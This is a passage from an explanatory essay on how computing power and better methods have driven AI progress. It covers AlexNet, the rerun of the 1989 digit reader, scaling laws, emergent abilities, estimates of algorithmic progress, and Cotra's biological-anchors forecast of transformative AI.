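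It is also doubtful that programmers in 1994 could have found this software on the computers they had. Christiano points out that some of the knowledge in modern programs comes from computers playing or analysing enormous numbers of games. Reliably detecting an improvement of five Elo points takes around ten thousand games. Even at one minute a game, testing a single change would have taken a 1994 PC about a week.

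## Image recognition in 2012: an old method on faster chips

In image recognition the method came before the hardware, whereas in chess a desktop computer of 1994 was fast enough for a program that nobody had yet written. Researchers had the main idea working by 1989, and in 2012 it beat every rival in a major contest, running on chips millions of times faster. People who think AI mainly lacked computing power often cite this case, but the 2012 winners also had a million labelled photographs and several new techniques.

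### Learning from examples

A neural network for images multiplies the brightness of each pixel by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through further layers until it has a score for each possible label. To train it, a computer runs an image with a known label through the network, uses backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly, and moves on to the next image. LeCun (2019) describes this in *Deep Learning Hardware* as showing a machine examples instead of programming it.

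Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and the sums within a layer don't depend on one another. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs needs nearly 17 million multiplications, which a computer can do in any order or all at once. Graphics chips suit the job because their makers designed them to colour millions of pixels at the same time.

### A digit reader from 1989, run again in 2022

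*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional network trained to read digits from American mail. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights across the whole image, since a pen stroke looks much the same wherever it appears. This one had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5% of the digits in a test set. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), reported a 1% error rate when the program could reject the roughly 9% of digits that were hardest to classify.

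In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on his laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original run. The original images had apparently been lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. He then added newer methods one at a time, and separately tried more data.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
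|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 102 |
| Same design, 2022 | 82 |
| Newer ways of measuring and correcting errors | 72 |
| Also shifting the training images by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Also dropout and a simpler formula for each neuron | 32 |
| 1989 methods, seven times as many images | 54 |
| Newer methods and seven times as many images | 24 |

Speed by itself made no difference to accuracy. The gap between the first two rows probably comes from the different images and from details Karpathy had to guess. The newer methods cut the errors by about 60%, and more data alone cut them by about a third.

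But the improvements needed more computation. Karpathy estimated that the newer methods would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve. The run with the old methods and more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images. This was about 30 times the original work and would have taken the Sun three months. Finding the improvements would also have been slow, because at twelve days a run, a researcher in 1989 could have tested about thirty changes a year. Moravec had the same difficulty with his cart.

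### AlexNet

In 2009 a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by paid online workers. From 2010 a yearly contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of these pictures, in 1,000 categories, and counted a program's answer as wrong if its five best guesses did not include the correct label.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and it trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for video games. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network had an error rate of about 18%.

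Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, worked out AlexNet's training compute in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The network needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network, so

0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

As a check, they multiplied the cards' rated speed by the training time, assuming the program ran at a third of that speed. The two estimates agreed to within about 10%.

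The same counting method gives about 6 × 10^10 FLOP for training the 1989 digit reader, so training AlexNet took nearly eight million times as much computation. At the pace of the 1989 run, the Sun workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

Hardware was not the only thing missing in 2011. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips since at least 2006, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), and by 2009 one such network had 100 million weights, more than AlexNet. Another team's deep convolutional networks had already beaten every competitor in a contest to recognise traffic signs. The large set of labelled photographs was newer, and it mattered because a network with 60 million weights can memorise a small collection of images without learning anything that applies to new ones.

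Even 1.2 million photographs were too few on their own, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues added cropped and mirrored copies and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. They also used a simpler formula for each neuron's output, which made training about six times faster in a test on a smaller network.

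The runner-up is the best evidence that data and chips were not enough. Its team had the same photographs and could have bought the same cards, but it used a fairly simple learning program on top of image features that people had designed by hand. That approach had barely improved since the previous year's contest, and it could not have made much use of a hundred times more computation. AlexNet could have, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that their results should improve simply with faster chips and bigger collections of images. In 2015 a much deeper network, ResNet, won the contest with an error rate of 3.6%. By OpenAI's count, one version of ResNet took about twenty times AlexNet's compute to train, though ResNet also needed a new way of connecting layers.

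### The growth of training compute

AlexNet's results persuaded many researchers that larger networks were worth the extra computing power. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold by 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of chip improvement, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Typical large runs used one to eight graphics chips from 2012 to 2014 and ten to a hundred in the next two years.

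Later estimates of the growth rate are much lower.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs, 2012–2017 | 11-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Notable models, 2012–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest models at any time, 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, current summary | Leading language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

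OpenAI's figure was about right for its period. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, using twice as many models. But the period was short and ended with unusually large game-playing programs, which spent most of their compute simulating games to learn from. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used more than 10^31 FLOP. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, which is a billion times as much as AlexNet but tens of thousands of times less than if the old trend had continued. Developers now publish few such figures, so larger undisclosed runs may exist.

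Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the rapid early growth in training compute. Until about 2018, most experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly with existing hardware. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build. On this account, AI had a hardware overhang when AlexNet appeared, and part of the growth that followed came from using it up. Since 2018, adding more chips has been the largest source of growth, at about 40% of the total for the ten largest models, according to Epoch AI.

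The compute needed for any fixed result was falling at the same time. Hernandez and Tom Brown, both at OpenAI, found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012 (cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). With the methods of 2019, Krizhevsky's two cards could have trained a network to match AlexNet in about three hours. A single good graphics card from late 2006, rated at about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, could have done so in a little over a day if the program used a third of that speed and fitted in the card's small memory. The hardware was therefore probably sufficient about six years before AlexNet for anyone with the 2019 methods and the photographs.

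Computing power also helped researchers find those methods. EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the comparison, came partly from a program that tries out designs automatically. An earlier search of this kind trained 12,800 networks and used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, by OpenAI's count. Better methods lowered the threshold, but researchers needed far more compute than that to discover some of them.

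Other important ideas needed very little computing power. OpenAI estimated that the original Transformer used about sixteen times AlexNet's compute, and that the 2014 paper on Adam, now a standard way of adjusting weights, used less than an eighth of it. These figures leave out failed experiments, so they understate the total compute used. But a shortage of chips had clearly not held these ideas back.

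### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that seventy years of AI research showed that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He wrote that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains eventually stop and the approach can get in the way of progress. Search and learning continue to improve as computers do. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition, where networks that learn their own features had replaced hand-designed features.

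Moravec thought that slow computers made success nearly impossible, whereas Sutton advised researchers to choose methods that will benefit from faster computers later. The 2012 contest supports Sutton's advice, since the runner-up used hand-built features, the kind of knowledge he warned against.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, replied to Sutton within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that a convolutional network contains a human insight, that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, and that a network would need far more computation to learn this from scratch. He thought existing networks needed more built-in knowledge, such as the ability to see a colour as the same in different lighting. He also objected that these networks need huge collections of examples where people need only a few, that only large companies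 could afford the training, and that chips were improving more slowly. In Brooks's view, Sutton had left out the total resources a solution requires, including the human ingenuity that goes into designing networks and special chips.

Karpathy's results support Brooks at small scale. Shifting the training images by a pixel, which builds in the knowledge that a moved 7 is still a 7, reduced errors more than any other single step. Karpathy also tried a small version of the Vision Transformer, which has less knowledge of images built in, and it did worse than the convolutional network. But the full-sized Vision Transformer, introduced in 2020 by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, matched or beat the best convolutional networks after training on 300 million images, though it fell behind them when trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million. Built-in knowledge seems to help most when data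 and computation are scarce, which is close to Sutton's point.

Brooks was right that the cost would shut out most universities. The slowdown in chip improvement that he warned about mattered less than he expected, because companies bought many more chips.

Sutton has since declined to treat language models as a clear success for his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also enormous amounts of human knowledge, in the form of text. He expected them to reach the limits of that text and lose out to systems that learn from their own experience. This is consistent with the essay, but it also shows how hard the lesson is to test. If Sutton is unsure whether the systems built with the most computation are an example of it, their success is only weak evidence for or against it.

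### The hardware lottery

Chips are much better at some calculations than others, though Sutton and Brooks treat computation as a general resource. Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines, and neural networks are one of her main examples. Their central methods existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly, and they did well only after graphics chips, built for video games, turned out to suit them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same work with a few graphics chips.

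Before there were suitable chips, some researchers had to build their own machines. LeCun writes that in the Perceptron, a neural network of the 1950s, each weight was an electrical dial turned by a motor. He also writes that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced neural network research throughout its history.

Karpathy saw the same effect on a small scale when he moved the 1989 digit reader from his laptop to an A100. The A100 is far faster on paper, but training became slower because the program handles one image at a time, and the A100 gets its speed from handling many together. He expected a version rewritten to suit the chip to run about 100 times faster than the original did on the laptop.

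Hooker worries about ideas that nobody rewrites for existing chips, or that can't be rewritten for them. Her example is capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's inventors, and his group proposed as an improvement on convolutional networks. Capsule networks rely on steps that run poorly on chips designed to multiply large tables of numbers. They might have disappointed on any hardware, but researchers can't easily tell, because a fair trial would need a different chip, and companies rarely design chips for ideas that have not yet succeeded.

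## Language models: steady scaling and sudden abilities

After AlexNet, researchers expected larger networks to do better but could not say by how much. For language models, they can now make a fair estimate before training starts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights). The error fell smoothly as size, data and compute grew, with no sign of a hardware threshold.

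### Error as a floor plus a shrinking term

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its error, or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%. No model can reach a loss of zero, because many different words could reasonably follow most phrases.

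A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs. In its plainest form, the loss is a floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of the training compute, C. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted such a law to more than 400 models, and Gundlach and colleagues simplify it to roughly

loss = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10^19 / C)^0.154.

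| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.91 | 2.60 | 7% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.45 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.22 | 1.91 | 15% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.11 | 1.80 | 17% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss that a better model could remove. More compute always helps, but each further gain requires far more of it than the last.

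The 2020 law had no floor, meaning no minimum loss, and each tenfold increase in compute cut the whole loss by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, but they saw no flattening in their data. The value of the floor is still uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, while *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis of their runs, put it at 1.8. If 1.8 is right, the loss in the last row of the table is already at the floor, so the formula can't be trusted that far beyond the runs it was fitted to.

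### What the 2022 law corrected

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, their advice was to make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

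Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters, Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and another model had 530 billion, but all three saw only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they spent about as much compute as Gopher had used on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of its size, and gave it more than four times as much text. Their fitted formula shows why this helped:

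loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

According to the formula, Gopher was so large that its limited size added very little to its prediction error, while its shortage of training text added five times as much. By the same formula, a run that balanced model size and text well could have matched Gopher with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the compute. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

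Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to how Kaplan's team had set up its runs. A training program adjusts the weights by smaller amounts as a run nears its end. Kaplan's team used one fixed schedule for these adjustments for every model, so a model measured partway through a long run performed worse than one trained in a short run planned to end at that point. Many of the team's models were also small, with under 100 million parameters. The companies that followed the 2020 law therefore had a modest hardware overhang, because they lacked only a correct rule for dividing up their compute.

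Developers still use scaling laws to forecast the results of a large run from small ones, since they can usually afford the large run only once. But they no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the finished model. Suppose a developer trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 7.4 trillion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, it would match Chinchilla with about 5% more training compute and cost a fifth as much to run. This example extrapolates from their runs, which stopped at 500 billion tokens, but companies do train this way. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, says that leading models are trained on up to 100 times more text than Chinchilla's ratio would suggest.

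### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but people usually want to know whether the model can do arithmetic or write a working program, which the law doesn't predict. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply.

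This is the closest modern equivalent of Moravec's claim about engines. But Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP on the same test, five times as much as GPT-3, so the ability depended on how developers built and trained the model as well as on compute.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jump often comes from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so when a task takes several steps and a single error spoils the answer, steady improvement at each step looks like a sudden one.

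| Accuracy per step | Ten-step answers fully right | Hundred-step answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A researcher who looks only at the second column sees a model that can't do the task, then one that sometimes can, then one that usually can. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic based on how close each answer was to the correct one, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with model size.

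The reply is convincing about many of the curves, but the threshold still matters to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit in the account number sends a bank transfer to the wrong account. The hundred-step column shows that models become able to do longer tasks later, even though they improve gradually.

The reply also makes abilities predictable only for someone who has the right partial score in advance. A forecaster needs to know how many steps a task has, whether errors in one step affect the next, and whether the model can catch its own mistakes. These are easy to work out for arithmetic but not for proving a theorem or planning a cyberattack, so a developer could still be surprised by new abilities in those areas.

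Repeated attempts can also shift the threshold if a computer can check the answers. A model that succeeds 35% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer in five independent tries. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 700 tries for an even chance. Extra tries don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Later work supports a smooth underlying trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on each test follows an S-curve, so the score barely changes with ability when the test is much too hard or much too easy. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in a nearly straight line, although they went from failing individual tests to solving them within a few years or even months. An early model and a much better successor might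 both score zero on a very hard mathematics test, so the test would not show the improvement. Some of the smoothness comes from the method, which describes every model with one number and would blur a jump in a single skill.

Thresholds may be more real for training methods than for abilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training models to reason or to follow human preferences would plausibly have been a waste of time at GPT-2's scale but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, an experimenter with a small computer might try the right idea, see no benefit and drop it, which is close to what Moravec said happened to AI in the 1970s.

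### How much better the methods became

The scaling law holds the training method fixed, so it doesn't measure how much methods improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that improvement using results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It fits the Chinchilla law with an extra term that lets each parameter and each token count for more in later years. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so by this estimate added compute contributed more than better methods.

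Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data showed a gain even half that size, and they warned that some improvements might work only at large scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that such estimates assume every developer has equally good methods in a given year. But developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might buy fewer chips because it is already ahead, or more because it gains more from each one. Either choice mixes the effect of methods with the effect of scale. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 17% or 93%, depending on which choice was more common.

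Whitfill also roughly estimated the error. In experiments that hold the method fixed, loss falls with more data at an exponent about nine times as large as in Ho and colleagues' historical records. If the records understate the effect of data by that much, the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate this way would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. That is surely too small, because controlled experiments on tiny models alone have found a nearly eightfold gain. But Whitfill offered the correction only as a first pass, and the basic objection is sound.

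### Methods that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They compared a small modern Transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the leading kind of language network before the Transformer. They also undid individual improvements and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, well short of the 21.7 times expected if the individual gains had multiplied. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts for each token brings the total to about 76, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold.

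The team's explanation is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. When they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, the Transformer's loss fell faster.

| Comparison | Transformer's gain in efficiency over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| At a loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9-fold |
| At a loss of 2.5 above the floor | 29-fold |
| At the compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77-fold |
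| At the compute typical of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP (extrapolated, for an early Transformer) | 352-fold |

The gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's also depends on scale, because the two rules are similar for small models but diverge for large ones. At 2023 levels, the gain was another 3.7-fold. Everything else added 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

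The total is much less certain than the growth in the Transformer's advantage within the tested range, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold, which doesn't depend on extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves more than 100,000-fold. If the difference between the two curves' exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

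The two totals also cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total starts in 2014. The totals work out to about 2.1-fold and threefold a year, respectively.

If the pattern holds at larger scales, ideas and computing power are hard to separate, as with modern chess software on modern computers. In 2017, the Transformer would have looked like a useful improvement to a researcher with a small machine and a breakthrough to one with a large machine. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Measured against an LSTM, a series of modern models improves in efficiency by 63% a year, because each is larger than the last and the Transformer's lead widens with size. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series stays twice as efficient, so it shows no improvement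 over time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this to an extreme with a simple model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing in that model, progress would eventually stop too. The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual way of calculating algorithmic progress is wrong, which is too strong a claim for an experiment of this size. Epoch AI's essay, whose author also worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, treats the result as strong support for scale-dependence but not a "slam-dunk".

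Better training text is another likely source of the gains. The Dwarkesh Podcast team trained models on different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on question-answering tests because loss isn't comparable between different collections of text. Better text improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest text and design improved it only 15-fold over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

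Results from small models may overstate the value of careful filtering, since small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. Another point from the podcast is that many improvements in model design saved little compute but kept training runs for very large models from breaking down. Efficiency figures leave out these improvements even when the largest models depend on them.

Direct comparisons leave little doubt that progress has been fast. According to an Epoch AI essay, OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The essay's best guess for all training, including the stages after pre-training, is tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Several other estimates are near threefold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues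 that this agreement is a coincidence because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it.

### GPT-5 and Grok 4

In the summer of 2025, xAI and OpenAI released Grok 4 and GPT-5 about a month apart. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute, which would put GPT-5 at about 10^26 FLOP. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Grok 4 scores 2.51, a difference of about three months of progress at the recent pace.

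This is good evidence that Grok 4's level of ability did not require as much compute as it used, but weaker evidence that compute no longer matters. By the Chinchilla formula, a fivefold difference in compute at this scale changes the predicted loss by only 0.02, so a developer with better methods could plausibly make up the difference. If methods become three times as efficient each year, OpenAI would have needed a lead of about 18 months, and if they become ten times as efficient, about eight months. Both companies also used far more compute than anyone had a few years earlier, and the comparison doesn't show what either would have achieved with a hundredth as much.

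Training totals can also leave out compute spent elsewhere. A developer can train a model partly on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the language model it learned from, for 3% of the training compute. People usually count only the smaller model's training, which makes a distilled model look very efficient even though someone had to train the larger one first. It is unknown whether distillation explains any of GPT-5's efficiency. GPT-5's training total also leaves out OpenAI's experiments, which a rival would have had to repeat or do without.

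The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77, o1 2.28, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. If the claim is right, OpenAI gained more than a year and a half of progress without a larger pre-training run. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest chat model on release in early 2025, scores only 2.09, less than the much smaller o1-mini.

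### How reasoning changed the sums

The o1, o3 and GPT-5 models gained much of this ability from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. The model writes many attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In the ten-step example, this makes each step more accurate and sometimes leads the model to go back and fix an error. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

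Pre-training uses most of its compute to adjust weights, but in reinforcement learning the model also has to produce its attempts, which are often very long, and producing them is inference. A smaller model needs less compute for each attempt. The Dwarkesh Podcast team gives this, along with the cost of serving customers, as a reason for training models on so much more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. In 2022, the calculation was how a developer could get the lowest loss from one training run. It now also includes reinforcement learning and every answer the model will ever give.

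Reasoning also makes each answer more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the prices of running models on standard tests from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. But the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

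A new ability may first appear at a price few people would pay and become affordable a year or two later. This weakens the case for a simple hardware threshold and for any law based only on training compute.

*The Price of Progress* also estimates how much of the improvement came from spending more per answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed price improved about half as fast as scores overall. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on a mathematics competition and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. This is probably because answers in those fields are easy to check, so developers could improve the model itself with reinforcement learning and pay for the extra compute once, during training, instead of with every answer.

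## Forecasting AI from the brain's computing power

Moravec estimated only the computing power needed to run a human-like mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computation needed to train one. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimate of the training compute on several comparisons with biology, so people call the method "biological anchors".

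1. Estimate the training compute that transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy each year and how much a developer would spend on one training run, and multiply the two.
4. Find the first year in which the affordable compute is at least the required compute.
5. Repeat this for many possible requirements, weight each by its plausibility, and add up the results to get a probability for each year.

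Cotra thought transformative AI might well come from many systems working together, as the Industrial Revolution came from many technologies. She modelled a single huge training run because this brute-force route gives a rough upper bound on the arrival date.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Cotra's figure for the brain came from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considered four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

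The method Carlsmith trusted most counts what the brain's parts do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a short version in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of Cotra's report. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and a computer needs perhaps one FLOP to reproduce a signal's effect, which gives about 10^15 FLOP/s. All these factors are uncertain, and Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

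Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method, which scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. He doubted that anyone knew how much computation it would take to fully reproduce the retina, or that the rest of the brain resembles it. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells suggested higher estimates, but he thought them even weaker evidence.

Carlsmith also used physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP of work it does, it does the work of at most that many FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not think this argument was conclusive, though it persuaded several of his experts. He briefly mentioned a fourth method, based on how much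 information the brain moves around.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. Moravec's 10^14 and Sandberg's 10^16 both fall within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. This agreement only mildly supports any of the estimates, because the range spans a factor of 10,000 and even a poor estimate could fall within it.

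If Carlsmith was right, the hardware to run a human-level system already existed in 2020. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But Carlsmith pointed out that this comparison leaves out training. One image network took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times the 10^10 or so it needs to classify a picture. His figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts. A researcher who simulated a brain-sized network lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the network's connections, so his program had to regenerate them at every step.

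### The anchors

Cotra used six comparisons, which differ enormously in the compute they imply.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
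| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with tasks of days to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation done by animals with neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The medians are from Epoch AI's summary of the report, and the weights are from Alexander's review. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, whereas Alexander gives the reverse. Both sources leave 10% for the possibility that transformative AI needs more compute than any of the anchors suggest.

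The lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI from the computation a brain does in about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 10^24 FLOP, only a few times the training compute of GPT-3. Cotra thought this was much too low, because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones and because somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if so little compute were enough. She raised the median estimate by a factor of 10,000.

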